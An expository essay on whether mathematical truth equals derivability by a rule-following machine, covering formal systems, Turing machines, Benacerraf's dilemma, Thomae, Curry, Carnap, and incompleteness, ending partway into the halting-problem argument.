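# Whether mathematical truth is what a rule-following machine can derive

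## What a formal system is and how a machine can run one

Formalism is a family of views in the philosophy of mathematics on which doing mathematics means transforming strings of symbols according to fixed rules. Its best-known rival, platonism, holds that mathematicians describe numbers, sets and other abstract objects, which exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011) compares the formalist's picture to ludo or chess, which people play without supposing that the pieces stand for anything. A formalist still has to explain why 7 + 5 = 12 is true and 7 + 5 = 13 is false, as nearly everyone accepts. If the numerals stand for nothing, the difference has to come from the rules.

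The derivability thesis is the claim that, for a mathematical sentence, being true is the same as being derivable by a rule-following machine. A person or a machine can apply the rules without insight, just by comparing the shapes of symbols. Logicians in the 1930s gave "derivable" and "machine" the exact definitions needed to test the thesis.

### The parts of a formal system

A formal system consists of an alphabet, rules for forming formulas, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones based only on their shape. László E. Szabó, a philosopher at Eötvös University in Budapest, sets out a small formal system for group theory in *Mathematical Facts in a Physicalist Ontology*. Mathematicians ordinarily think of a group as a collection of things with a way of combining any two to get a member of the collection, one member that changes nothing when combined with another,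 and an inverse for each member that undoes it. The integers form a group under addition. The formal system contains only symbols and rules, without any of this explanation.

Its alphabet has variables x, y, z and so on, a constant e, function symbols i and p, the sign =, brackets and a comma, and the logical signs ∀, ¬ and →. A human reader will take e as "identity", i as "inverse", p as "product", and the logical signs as "for all", "not" and "if … then", but the rules do not depend on these readings.

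Szabó takes the rules for forming formulas for granted. Under the standard rules, a term is a variable, or e, or an expression i(t) or p(t, s), where t and s are already terms. A formula is an expression t = s between terms, or one of ¬φ, (φ → ψ) and ∀xφ, where φ and ψ are already formulas. So p(e, x) = x is a formula and "= x ) →" is not.

Three axioms concern groups. The words in brackets give their usual readings and are not part of the system:

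- G1: p(p(x, y), z) = p(x, p(y, z)) (when we combine three things in a row, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair we combine first)
- G2: p(e, x) = x (combining e with anything leaves that thing unchanged)
- G3: p(i(x), x) = e (combining a thing's inverse with the thing itself gives e)

Nine more axioms supply the logic, six for the connectives and "for all" (PC1 to PC6) and three for equality (E1 to E3). Most of these are patterns. PC1, for example, is (φ → (ψ → φ)), and every formula of that shape counts as an axiom. The system therefore has infinitely many axioms, but we can still tell whether a given formula is one by checking it against a dozen patterns.

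The two rules are modus ponens, which yields ψ from φ and (φ → ψ), and generalization, which yields ∀xφ from φ.

A derivation is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier ones by a rule. A theorem is a formula that ends some derivation. Szabó's example derives p(e, p(e, e)) = e in nine lines. To keep lines 7 and 8 short, the letters Q, R and S stand there for the full formulas of lines 4, 6 and 9:

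| Line | Formula | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p(e, x) = x | axiom G2 |
| 2 | ∀x p(e, x) = x | generalization on line 1 |
| 3 | (∀x p(e, x) = x → p(e, e) = e) | axiom PC6, e for x |
| 4 | p(e, e) = e | modus ponens on 2 and 3 |
| 5 | (∀x p(e, x) = x → p(e, p(e, e)) = p(e, e)) | axiom PC6, p(e, e) for x |
| 6 | p(e, p(e, e)) = p(e, e) | modus ponens on 2 and 5 |
| 7 | (Q → (R → S)) | axiom E3 |
| 8 | (R → S) | modus ponens on 4 and 7 |
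| 9 | p(e, p(e, e)) = e | modus ponens on 6 and 8 |

By axiom E3, used in line 7, if t = s, then whatever holds of t holds of s. Here it lets e replace the p(e, e) to the right of the equals sign in line 6. PC6 passes from "all x" to a particular case, but Szabó's list contains a slip. As printed, PC6 allows only another variable to replace x, while line 3 puts in the constant e and line 5 the term p(e, e). Changing "any variable" to "any term" fixes this. Most logicians would make the correction without noticing, but a machine working from the printed list would reject the derivation at line 3.

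The same subject can have more than one formal system, so "derivable" always means derivable from particular axioms by particular rules. Logicians write Σ ⊢ A for "A is derivable from the axioms Σ". In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh describes how William McCune used the theorem-proving program OTTER to show that a single equation, x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u, suffices as an axiom for groups. The program's proof is about thirty lines long, and a human reader struggles to get from the first line to the second.

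### Why a machine can check a derivation

To check line 9 of a derivation, a machine first tests whether the line is a formula, then whether it fits any axiom pattern. If it fits none, the machine looks for an earlier line φ such that (φ → line 9) is also an earlier line. With eight earlier lines, there are at most 64 pairs to try. Last, the machine tests whether line 9 consists of ∀ and a variable followed by some earlier line. Each step compares finitely many marks with finitely many others, and the same steps can check every line of a derivation of any length.

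In a 1933 lecture, Kurt Gödel said that the rules of inference "refer only to the outward structure of the formulas, not to their meaning" (quoted in Sieg 2006, *On mind & Turing's machines*). He added that someone who knew no mathematics, or a machine, could therefore apply them, and that there can be no doubt about which cases a rule covers.

The idea was already thirty years old. David Hilbert published a set of axioms for Euclid's geometry in 1899, and Henri Poincaré, in his review of the book, imagined giving them to what Venkatesh translates as a "logical machine". He had a real machine in mind. *Logical Piano Lessons* (Dunning, 2022) recounts how the economist William Stanley Jevons hired a clockmaker to build a device that performed logical reasoning. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) collects Poincaré's remarks on the subject. He thought the method was deadly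 for teaching and stifling for research, and later compared it to the legendary Chicago machine that took in live pigs and turned out hams and sausages. But he granted that it had one unique use. Because a machine has no intuition, if it can derive all the theorems from the stated axioms, then the proofs don't depend on an axiom that nobody noticed.

Hilbert's own book shows why that use matters. One of its axioms says that for any two segments there is a number n such that n copies of one, laid end to end, pass beyond the other. Nothing earlier in the book defines "number", and human readers had taken its meaning for granted for more than a century. In *Where are the Natural Numbers in Hilbert's Foundations of Geometry?*, Scott and Fleuriot (2019) constructed the natural numbers from Hilbert's first two groups of axioms, those for incidence and order, and checked every step with a program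 called HOL Light.

Computers can now check proofs on a scale no human reader could match. In September 2026, a group of about ten thousand software agents proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time. The certificate is 616,000 lines written in the language of the proof checker Lean. When Gamburd wrote, nobody was publicly known to have read even the accompanying 166 pages in full.

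### Turing's machine, and how it lists theorems

Machines such as pianos and laptops vary too much to reason about in general. Alan Turing gave a definition that covers all of them in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol from a finite set. The machine scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table specifies whether to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next.

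One of Turing's example machines has four states and begins on a blank tape. In state 1 it prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right and enters state 3. In state 3 it prints 1, moves right and enters state 4, and in state 4 it moves right and returns to state 1. It prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, on every other square. Other machines use the squares in between for rough notes.

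Turing argued that such simple equipment suffices by considering a person who calculates on paper. That person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can take in only so many at a glance (nobody can immediately see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number), and can be in only finitely many relevantly different states of mind. If the work is broken into small enough steps, a table can specify each one. Turing admitted that this kind of argument is fundamentally an appeal to intuition. It has held up well, and the derivability thesis depends on it, because without an agreed limit on what a rule-following machine can do, a defender of the thesis could answer every objection by imagining a more capable machine.

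Such a machine can list all the theorems of the group system, as follows.

1. Write the variables as x, x′, x″ and so on, so that two symbols do for all of them, and add a mark that separates one line from the next. The whole alphabet then has thirteen symbols.
2. Run through every finite string of these symbols, the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order.
3. Cut each string at the separating marks and check, in the way described above, whether the pieces form a derivation.
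4. If they do, print the last piece. Either way, go on to the next string.

Every theorem is the last line of some derivation, and every derivation is a finite string with a definite place in the order. So the machine eventually prints every theorem, and it prints nothing else. Logicians call a set computably enumerable when some abstract machine can list its members in this way.

In a neater method, Turing treated the making of a proof as a series of choices between 0 and 1, put a 1 in front of the series, and read the result as a binary number. The choices 0, 1, 1 become 1011, which is eleven. Each proof then has a number, and the machine carries out the proofs in numerical order.

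"Sooner or later" can mean a very long time. Szabó's nine lines contain about two hundred symbols, so the string-by-string procedure must go through more than 10²⁰⁰ shorter strings first. No device will ever reach p(e, p(e, e)) = e this way, though a student can find it in a minute. The procedure shows what an abstract machine can do, not what is practical.

### Listing is not deciding

Gödel illustrated the difference with two imaginary machines in a 1939 logic course at Notre Dame, which Sieg quotes at length. The first has a crank, and each turn makes it write down one tautology of the predicate calculus (the logic of "for all" and "not" that underlies the group system). Every tautology appears after enough turns. The second is like a typewriter. One types in a formula, and a bell rings if the formula is a tautology and stays silent if it is not. For the logic of "not" and "if … then"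 alone, engineers could build the typewriter, since a formula with n sentence letters has only 2ⁿ cases to check. For the full predicate calculus, only the crank machine is possible.

If a formula is a theorem, the listing machine will print it after some finite time. If it is not, the machine runs on without printing it, but the formula's absence so far never shows that it won't appear later. Turing noted that listing would be enough to decide whether a sentence is a theorem if the system were consistent and, for every sentence, either it or its negation were a theorem. The machine would then eventually print one of the two, which would give the answer.

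The group system does not meet that condition. The sentence ∀x∀y p(x, y) = p(y, x) means that the order of combination does not matter. Neither this sentence nor its negation is a theorem, for reasons given in the next few paragraphs, so the machine will never print either one.

Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every formula of the predicate calculus, whether it is provable, so no general test can replace waiting for a proof to appear. For each machine M, he constructed a formula that is provable if and only if M ever prints the symbol 0. A machine that decided provability could therefore be used to decide, for every M, whether M ever prints 0. Turing had already shown that no machine can do this, by assuming a deciding machine exists, applying it to a machine built from it, and deriving a contradiction.

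### Derivable, and true under an interpretation

So far the symbols have meant nothing. An interpretation gives them meaning by fixing a collection of things for the variables to range over, choosing one of them for e, and assigning operations to i and p. In one interpretation, the variables range over the integers, e is 0, i(x) is −x, and p(x, y) is x + y. Then p(e, p(e, e)) = e means that 0 + (0 + 0) = 0, which is true. In another, the variables range over the six ways of turning or flipping an equilateral triangle so that it lands on its own outline. Here e is doing nothing, i(x) is undoing x, and p(x, y) is doing y and then x. The axioms hold in both interpretations, but in the second the formula means that doing nothing three times amounts to doing nothing.

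The sentence about order is true of the whole numbers, because addition does not depend on order. It is false of the triangle, because a turn followed by a flip leaves the triangle in a different position from the flip followed by the turn. Modus ponens and generalization never lead from truths to a falsehood, so every theorem is true wherever the axioms are. The sentence is therefore not a theorem, since it is false of the triangle, and neither is its negation, which is false of the whole numbers.

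By Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, a formula is derivable in a system of this kind if and only if it is true under every interpretation that makes the axioms true. But a formula can be true under one particular interpretation without being derivable. This is not a problem for the group axioms, which are supposed to fit many structures. In arithmetic, however, people think they are talking about one structure, the natural numbers, and there Gödel's incompleteness theorems threaten the derivability thesis.

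In a system for arithmetic modulo 4, where counting returns to 0 after 3, the string 3 + 1 = 0 is a theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the thoroughgoing game formalist holds that this is enough to make it a correct utterance of that system, and that no further question of truth arises. This view is coherent, but any string is a theorem of some system, if only the one that has the string as an axiom. "Derivable by some machine or other" therefore excludes nothing, and the thesis has content only once its defender says which axioms and rules count.

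Szabó contrasts pure mathematics with physics. In physics, one can derive from Maxwell's equations that the field of a point charge has strength kQ/r², but whether charges actually behave this way is a separate question, which experiments answer. Szabó holds that pure mathematics has only the first kind of question, about what can be derived. The formula p(e, p(e, e)) = e is a "brick" in a system and expresses nothing. The statement that this formula has a derivation, {Group} ⊢ p(e, p(e, e)) = e, does express something, and it is true.

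That statement is not a line in any derivation of the group system. It belongs to the metatheory, the reasoning used to prove things about a formal system. Gottlob Frege, a logician and fierce critic of formalism, insisted on separating the game, which is derivation within the system, from the theory of the game. The theory creates a difficulty for formalists because it covers all formulas and all derivations. There are infinitely many of these, and too few ink marks to supply them. A particular ink mark is a token, and the pattern that many marks share is a type. The metatheory seems to need types that nobody has ever written down.

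### Three things "machine" could mean

The thesis that mathematical truth is what a rule-following machine can derive makes a different claim depending on whether the machine is abstract, an actual device or a device that could exist.

On the abstract reading, a sentence A is true exactly if the theorem-listing Turing machine for the chosen system would print A at some step. Time and tape have no limit, and the formulas are types. The American logician Haskell Curry thought of formal systems roughly this way. In a passage that Szabó quotes, Curry calls the system "a unique object of thought" that stays the same however one represents it. Very long proofs and faulty components pose no difficulty for this reading. Gödel's theorems do bear on it, and so do facts about what the rules will never produce, since no step of a run shows that a sentence will never appear. The reading also needs "at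 some step" to mean "after a finite number of steps", which raises the question of what fixes the meaning of "finite". A Turing machine with an endless tape is also itself a mathematical object, so a formalist who hoped to do without such objects would still need one.

On the actual-device reading, A is true exactly if some physical device prints it at some time. Szabó's example is a notebook computer with a CD whose program makes it print the theorems of a system one after another. Whether a given formula will appear on the screen depends on the laws of physics and the initial state of the computer and the disc. Taken strictly, this reading fails because each number n gives a theorem n = n, and the computers that people actually build will print only finitely many of them. Breakdowns raise a subtler problem. If a worn circuit causes the notebook to print 7 + 5 = 13, everyone will call it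 a mistake, but they can do so only if they have already said which system the notebook was running. This reading therefore raises the question of what makes a device run one formal system rather than another. It also raises the question of why the device exists and behaves so regularly. A Turing machine cannot wear out, and the abstract reading avoids both questions in that form.

On the possible-device reading, A is true exactly if the laws of nature allow a device that, started in the right condition, would derive A. Szabó compares this with chemistry. Eugen Baumann discovered in 1872 that a certain process produces PVC, but the laws of nature allowed such a process long before that, even if the universe had never contained a molecule of PVC. Likewise, a theorem can be true before anyone derives it, so this reading counts as true nearly all the sentences that the actual-device reading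 leaves out. But the laws of nature may also rule out a derivation that needs more time, matter or energy than there is. Sieg remarks that Turing machines can exist as physical devices only "up to a point".

The questions about what system a device runs, and what explains its behaviour, apply equally to possible and actual devices. Physical devices are also subject to the limits Gödel proved. A device that runs a system without error prints only theorems of that system, so it cannot print a sentence that the abstract machine cannot derive.

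## Why some identify mathematical truth with derivability

The derivability thesis is appealing mostly because of two observations. When someone doubts a mathematical claim, mathematicians answer with a proof. People can also check a proof by looking at symbols, so if truth is derivability, nobody has to explain how anyone comes to know about abstract objects.

### Mathematicians answer doubts with proofs

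Szabó starts from the common view that a sentence's meaning determines what would make it true or false. If platonists are right that p(e, p(e, e)) = e describes abstract objects, a mathematician who verifies the formula should at some point mention how things are with those objects and how people find out about them. Something similar should happen if mathematics describes mental constructions or features of the physical world. But when asked why the formula is true, or how anyone knows that it is, a mathematician gives only a derivation. Szabó concludes that mathematics has no use for a notion of truth apart from being proved.

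He supports this with a remark by the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett. Astronomers who want to test a hypothesis try to improve their instruments, but mathematicians look for a proof rather than try to sharpen their intuition. Until they find one, they aren't entitled to assert the hypothesis.

Group theory is a favourable example for Szabó because the group axioms just specify which structures count as groups, so nobody asks whether they are true. Set theorists do ask whether their axioms are true. Gödel, for example, wrote that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true", in a passage that *Mathematical Truth* (Benacerraf 1973) quotes and criticises. He also thought that mathematicians can test an axiom by working out its consequences in areas where their intuitions are clearer. A set theorist who weighs a new axiom in this way is more like Dummett's astronomer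 than like someone looking for a derivation.

People also seem to have known some mathematics without proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives two examples. Babylonian mathematicians of the early second millennium BC solved particular quadratic equations without stating any first principles, and in the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler reached results by analogy and by checking many cases. The entry explains that Euler's methods gave him knowledge because they tracked which results have proofs. That may be so, but a platonist can equally say his methods tracked the facts about numbers.

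The larger gap in Szabó's argument is between how people find out that a sentence is true and what makes it true. Historians learn about battles only from documents, remains and testimony, yet a battle that left no trace still took place. To rule out similarly undiscoverable truths in mathematics, the argument needs a further principle, that no mathematical sentence is true unless a proof could reveal it. Szabó defends this principle on grounds of economy. If people can know only the mathematical truths they learn from formal systems, there is no reason to believe in the objects that any other truths would be about. This is a fair reason not to assume the platonist's realm exists, but it doesn't show that the realm doesn't exist.

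Defenders of the thesis can also agree with platonists that a theorem's truth does not depend on anyone's knowing it, as the number theorist G. H. Hardy insisted in 1929, because the existence of a derivation does not depend on anyone's knowing it either. Landsman and Singh (2023), in *Is mathematics like a game?*, point out that even L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected much of Hilbert's mathematics, should have admitted that Hilbert's theorems were correct by Hilbert's own standards. They also quote Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, who wrote that the conviction that mathematicians prove "truths" can "obviously only be sentimental or metaphysical".

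### Benacerraf's dilemma

Benacerraf asked two things of any account of mathematical truth. It should explain truth in mathematics in the same way as truth elsewhere, and it should make it intelligible that people know some mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* calls these demands the semantic constraint and the epistemological constraint. To show how they conflict, Benacerraf compared two sentences:

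- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

The sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" both seem to have the form "There are at least three FGs that bear R to a". A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 is the sum of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 14. The logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for sentences of this kind in terms of what names refer to and what predicates apply to. On this account, the sentence about cities is true if at least three large cities are older than the thing that "New York" names. If we treat the sentence about numbers in the same way, it is true because 28, 496 and 8128 are perfect numbers greater than the thing that "17" names, so numbers have to exist.

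If mathematics describes numbers as platonists conceive them, it is hard to see how anyone knows about them. Benacerraf favoured a causal account of knowledge. On this account, if Hermione knows that the black object in her hand is a truffle, the fact that it is a truffle must be part of a causal explanation of her belief. Platonists usually hold that numbers are not in space or time and cause nothing, so numbers can't be part of such an explanation. A platonist may reject the causal account, but should still say something about how mathematicians' beliefs come to match the facts about objects nobody interacts with.

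If mathematical truth is derivability, it is much easier to explain how people know mathematics. They write derivations down, read them and agree on whether each step follows a rule. Benacerraf called such accounts "combinatorial", because they assign truth according to how symbols combine, and he granted that they leave little mystery about mathematical knowledge. On the abstract reading of the thesis, a derivation is a type and so an abstract object, as a number is. But unlike the number 28, a derivation of moderate length has instances on paper that people can look at.

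The thesis has trouble meeting the semantic constraint, because its defender has to explain why derivability counts as truth. Benacerraf illustrated the problem by imagining that we call a sentence "true" if it contains an even number of horseshoes (⊃, an older sign for "if … then"). Anyone can check whether a sentence has this property, but it has nothing to do with truth. Derivability is obviously a better candidate, and the natural explanation is that the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths. But someone who has no other notion of truth can't give that explanation.

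Derivability also differs from truth as we ordinarily understand it. We expect "A or B" to be true exactly if at least one of A and B is true, and "not A" to be true exactly if A is not. Let C be the sentence that the order of combination in a group does not matter. The group system derives "C or not C", but it derives neither C nor "not C". If truth is derivability in this system, then "C or not C" is true although neither part is, and "not C" fails to be true even though C isn't true. This is harmless for groups, but it would be more worrying for a sentence about the natural numbers.

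The two accounts of truth would also have to fit together wherever mathematical and other language mix. We can infer "at least two" from "at least three" whether we are counting cities or perfect numbers, presumably for the same reason. The deductivism entry gives the example "My favourite things are the number 7 and this chair". Nobody can establish this by derivation alone, since it concerns a particular chair, but if numerals in pure mathematics don't refer to anything, it is unclear what "the number 7" contributes to the sentence's meaning.

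Benacerraf thought that almost every account of mathematical truth satisfies either the constraint on truth or the constraint on knowledge at the expense of the other. The derivability thesis does well on knowledge, but its defenders still have a good deal to explain about truth.

### Thomae, Curry and Carnap

Formalists have responded to the semantic constraint in different ways. Game formalists hold that mathematical sentences have no meaning, and that writing "7 + 5 = 12" is just a permitted move in a game. Term formalists hold that mathematical sentences are meaningful but that numerals refer to symbols, perhaps to themselves, so arithmetic is a body of truths about symbols. Benacerraf did not count a view like term formalism as combinatorial, because it keeps the ordinary account of truth and changes only what mathematics is about.

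Term formalism needs infinitely many numerals, so its symbols must be types. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on formalism observes that types seem as abstract as numbers. Anyone who became a formalist to avoid abstract objects therefore has a reason to prefer game formalism.

Philosophers usually trace game formalism to Johannes Thomae, a mathematician at Jena. In an 1898 textbook on complex analysis, Thomae described arithmetic as "a game with signs which one may well call empty". He compared the signs to chess pieces, to which a player attributes only the properties that determine how they behave in the game. His colleague Frege attacked this sort of view over almost fifty pages of a 1903 book. Frege took a sign to be a written or printed mark, and remarked that an infinite series would then need an infinitely long blackboard and an infinite supply of chalk.

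Lawrence (2023), in *Frege, Thomae, and Formalism*, argues convincingly that Frege misread Thomae. The signs that mattered most to Thomae were infinite decimals, which nobody can write out in full. He wanted to construct the real numbers from the fractions without relying on geometrical pictures. He took sequences such as 3; 3.1; 3.14; 3.141; …, in which the differences between terms eventually stay below any given positive bound, and defined the sum of two sequences by adding them term by term. After checking that the sequences obey the usual laws of arithmetic, he could treat each one as a single number and ignore its endless terms. For Thomae, a sign represents a sequence treated this way. The comparison with chess illustrates this change, since a player stops thinking of a piece as brown and wooden and starts thinking of it as a bishop.

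Thomae also did not think that the formal view was the only way to look at numbers. He held that the number in his sentence "This equation is of degree three" has more than a formal meaning. He said that signs have no other content in the calculating game, which leaves open that they have content elsewhere. Earlier versions of the encyclopedia's entry on formalism followed Frege, but the entry now accepts Lawrence's correction. So Thomae, the supposed founder of game formalism, was not a game formalist and did not hold the derivability thesis. The position that Frege attacked still had a long influence, because later philosophers tried to build on it or avoid it.

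Haskell Curry came much closer to the thesis. In *Outlines of a Formalist Philosophy of Mathematics* (1951) he defined mathematics as "the science of formal systems". He rejected the comparison with games and thought of a formal system as a body of propositions. He held that for an elementary proposition of a system, being true is the same as being provable in that system. One of his sample systems has a single predicate, "provable", so all its elementary propositions have the form "φ is provable".

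Curry then allowed "not", "if" and the other logical words to combine elementary propositions into longer ones, such as "φ is not provable". This makes his position more complicated than its slogan, because "φ is not provable" is true when the system contains no proof of φ, and the absence of a proof isn't another proof in the same system.

Curry thought his view was free of metaphysics, since it doesn't matter which objects one takes as the basic elements of a system. But many systems have infinitely many elements, so he needs types as well. The formalism entry adds that topologists make conjectures about spaces, not about strings of symbols. This counts heavily against Curry if he was reporting what mathematicians mean. If he was proposing a replacement that keeps their results and drops the puzzling objects, he can accept that they meant something else.

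Rudolf Carnap, the most influential of the logical positivists, cared more about who chooses the rules of mathematics than about what mathematics describes. In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), he proposed that philosophers restate their disputes in frameworks, meaning formal languages with explicit axioms and rules. His principle of tolerance allows everyone to adopt whatever framework they like. "In logic, there are no morals," he wrote. Even an inconsistent framework counts as mathematics, though it is probably not useful. In 1950 he distinguished questions inside a framework from questions about it. Inside a framework for arithmetic, the rules settle whether there are infinitely many primes. Whether to adopt the framework is a practical decision, and Carnap thought that the philosopher's question "Do numbers really exist?" had no true answer beyond that. He would have said much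 the same about Gödel's question whether the axioms of set theory are true.

The formalism entry shows the problem with letting people choose any rules they like. Suppose someone adds two rules for applying ordinary arithmetic: the number of Fs is 0 if there is exactly one F, and it is 1 if there are none. Carnap's principle of tolerance permits these rules, but a bridge designer who relied on them would soon make mistakes. To be confident that the usual rules are safe, the designer needs to know that they will never lead from correct measurements to a false conclusion. Deriving a formula to this effect in some further system wouldn't help, since the principle allows anyone to set up a system that derives it. Gödel criticised Carnap along related lines. Carnap admitted rules with infinitely many premises, which no machine can apply, so he did not hold the derivability thesis in its strict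 form.

Landsman and Singh defend a current version of this view that gives up the idea that mathematical sentences are true. They point out that a chess position is neither true nor false, but the claim that legal play can lead to it is true or false. They hold, as Szabó does, that 7 + 5 = 12 is also neither true nor false, while "PA ⊢ 7 + 5 = 12", the claim that it can be derived in Peano arithmetic, is true.

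One advantage is that it is no longer paradoxical for the group system to derive "C or not C" while deriving neither C nor "not C". The disadvantage is that it sounds strange to deny that 7 + 5 = 12 is true, and Landsman and Singh admit that this takes getting used to.

Their version also makes explicit that "Σ ⊢ A", if true, is true in the ordinary sense. Every defender of the thesis needs this assumption, because if we read "Σ ⊢ A" as short for "a further system derives the formula that expresses Σ ⊢ A", we would have to read this new claim in the same way, and so on without end. The deductivism entry recommends avoiding this regress by accepting that a system either does or does not derive a given sentence. Landsman and Singh accept this too, and call it their only compromise towards realism.

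### Views that people confuse with the thesis

Hilbert's programme, intuitionism, deductivism and the philosopher Mary Leng's fictionalism all connect mathematical truth with proof or consequence, and are easily confused with the derivability thesis. They differ on what a sentence such as "There are infinitely many primes" means.

The usual proof that there are infinitely many primes goes back to Euclid. For any positive whole number n, n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so the smallest divisor of n! + 1 other than 1 is a prime greater than n. People who hold any of these views accept the proof, but they disagree about what it establishes.

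| View | What "There are infinitely many primes" means |
|---|---|
| Platonism | For every number there is a larger prime, and numbers exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. |
| Game formalism | Nothing. The rules allow a player to write it. |
| Term formalism | For every numeral there is a later one with a certain property, and numerals are symbols. |
| Derivability thesis | A chosen system, such as PA, derives the sentence. |
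| Hilbert's programme | Nothing by itself. It helps mathematicians reach conclusions that do have content. |
| Intuitionism | There is a construction that yields, for any given number, a larger prime. |
| Deductivism | The sentence follows from the axioms of arithmetic. |
| Leng's fictionalism | If things were as the axioms describe, there would have to be infinitely many primes. |

In the 1920s Hilbert divided mathematics into a finitary part, whose sentences have content, and an ideal part. "There is a prime between 6 and 121" is finitary, because a short search finds 7. "There are infinitely many primes" covers more cases than any search could, so on the usual reading it belongs to the ideal part. Hilbert compared ideal sentences to the points at infinity that geometers add to simplify their theory. Mathematicians could use them freely, provided that doing so never led to a finitary conclusion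 that finitary reasoning couldn't reach by itself. He hoped to prove by finitary means that this condition held, but most logicians think Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. Even success would not have led him to identify mathematical truth with derivability. In his account, particular cases make finitary sentences true, and derivations in the ideal part are valuable because they agree with those truths.

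Intuitionists connect truth with proof. Euclid's argument satisfies them because it gives a method for finding a prime larger than any given n, which is to calculate n! + 1 and look for its smallest divisor above 1. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism, held that a mathematical statement's truth depends on such a construction, which he took to be a series of mental acts. He thought that no written text could fully convey one, and he wanted to separate mathematics from language altogether. Later constructivists mostly dropped this theory of the mind, but many still refuse to equate provability with provability in some formal system. If mathematicians discover a convincing method of proof that goes beyond PA, an intuitionist can accept the results as true without changing the meaning of "true".

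Intuitionists also refuse to assert "A or not A" unless they can prove one side or the other, so they would not automatically accept "C or not C". This refusal doesn't separate them from the derivability thesis, because a formalist could adopt Arend Heyting's formal system for intuitionistic logic and identify truth with derivability in it.

What deductivism claims depends on the meaning of "follows". Bertrand Russell wrote in 1903 that pure mathematics consists of propositions of the form "p implies q", and Hilbert held a similar view around 1900. Neither clearly distinguished two senses of "follows". A statement follows syntactically from the axioms if logical rules derive it from them, and semantically if it is true under every interpretation that makes the axioms true. The deductivism entry uses "deductivism" only for the syntactic view and calls the semantic view eliminative structuralism.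 Syntactic deductivism is the derivability thesis restricted to rules of logic, whereas a formalist may allow any rules.

Syntactic deductivists therefore have the same difficulty as defenders of the thesis in explaining suppositions. Many students learn a proof of Euclid's theorem by contradiction that begins, "Suppose there are only finitely many primes." If the supposed sentence means that PA derives a certain formula, then the student is supposing something about PA. Unless PA is inconsistent, the contradiction would show only that PA doesn't derive the formula, which isn't what the student set out to prove. The entry suggests that deductivists treat the supposition as a temporary extra axiom and ask what PA derives with its help. This gets the proof right, but it means that the same words are interpreted differently after "suppose" than on their own.

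Gödel's completeness theorem shows that the two senses of "follows" agree for first-order logic, in which "for all" ranges only over individual objects such as numbers. The harder half of the proof shows that whatever follows in the semantic sense is derivable. Suppose the rules do not derive A from the axioms. Then adding "not A" to the axioms does not produce a contradiction. For any consistent set of first-order sentences, one can construct an interpretation that makes them all true, using the symbols of the language as the objects. In this case, the interpretation makes the axioms true and A false, so A does not follow from the axioms in the semantic sense.

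Derivability and semantic consequence no longer agree in second-order logic, where "for all" can also range over every collection of objects. Second-order arithmetic has an axiom that any collection containing 0, and containing n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every number. This rules out numbers other than 0, 1, 2 and so on. If we add a new name, c, and the infinitely many premises c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2, and so on, no interpretation makes all of these premises true together with the axioms, since c would have to be a number different from every number. So every statement, including 0 = 1, follows semantically from the axioms and premises together.

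But a derivation is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the premises. If it uses none beyond c ≠ 1000, we can interpret c as 1001, and all the premises it uses are true. Rules that never lead from truths to a falsehood will therefore never derive 0 = 1. This holds for any such rules, so adding better ones would not help us derive it. First-order arithmetic avoids this problem only because its axioms are too weak to exclude extra objects, one of which can serve as c.

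The deductivism entry gives the example of a sentence of arithmetic which states that the second-order axioms are consistent. If they are, the sentence is true of the natural numbers. It is then true under every interpretation of the axioms, because all of these have the same structure. So it follows semantically from the axioms alone, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot be derived from them. An eliminative structuralist who uses second-order logic will count the sentence as true, while someone who identifies truth with derivability from those axioms cannot.

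Fictionalists compare "There are infinitely many primes" to "Oliver Twist lived in London", which most people accept only in the sense that it is stated in Dickens's novel or follows from it. Mathematicians may put forward any consistent theory, and what is true in the theory is whatever follows from its axioms. For Leng, a fictionalist, this means whatever would necessarily hold if the axioms did, and she takes this necessity as basic instead of explaining it by derivations or interpretations. For this reason, the formalism entry does not count her as a formalist. A fictionalist of her kind could include the consistency sentence in the story of second-order arithmetic, although no machine can derive that sentence from the axioms.

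## Truths that a given machine cannot derive

The consistency sentence for second-order arithmetic is one of many sentences that seem true but that a given formal system does not derive. Every system that covers enough arithmetic fails to derive some such sentences, and the reason involves machines that never stop.

### What a list of arithmetical truths would make possible

A Turing machine halts when its table specifies no further step. Some machines halt, and others, like the one that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, run forever. Turing's work of 1936 implies that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine halts.

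Suppose such a machine, D, existed. Then we could build a machine E that takes a description of any machine X and uses D to find out whether X halts when given its own description. If D's answer is yes, E runs forever, and if the answer is no, E halts. When E is given its own description, it therefore runs forever if D's answer is that it will halt, and halts if D's answer is that it will run forever, so D is wrong either way. The result also covers machines that start on a blank tape, because a machine can have extra states that first write the input.

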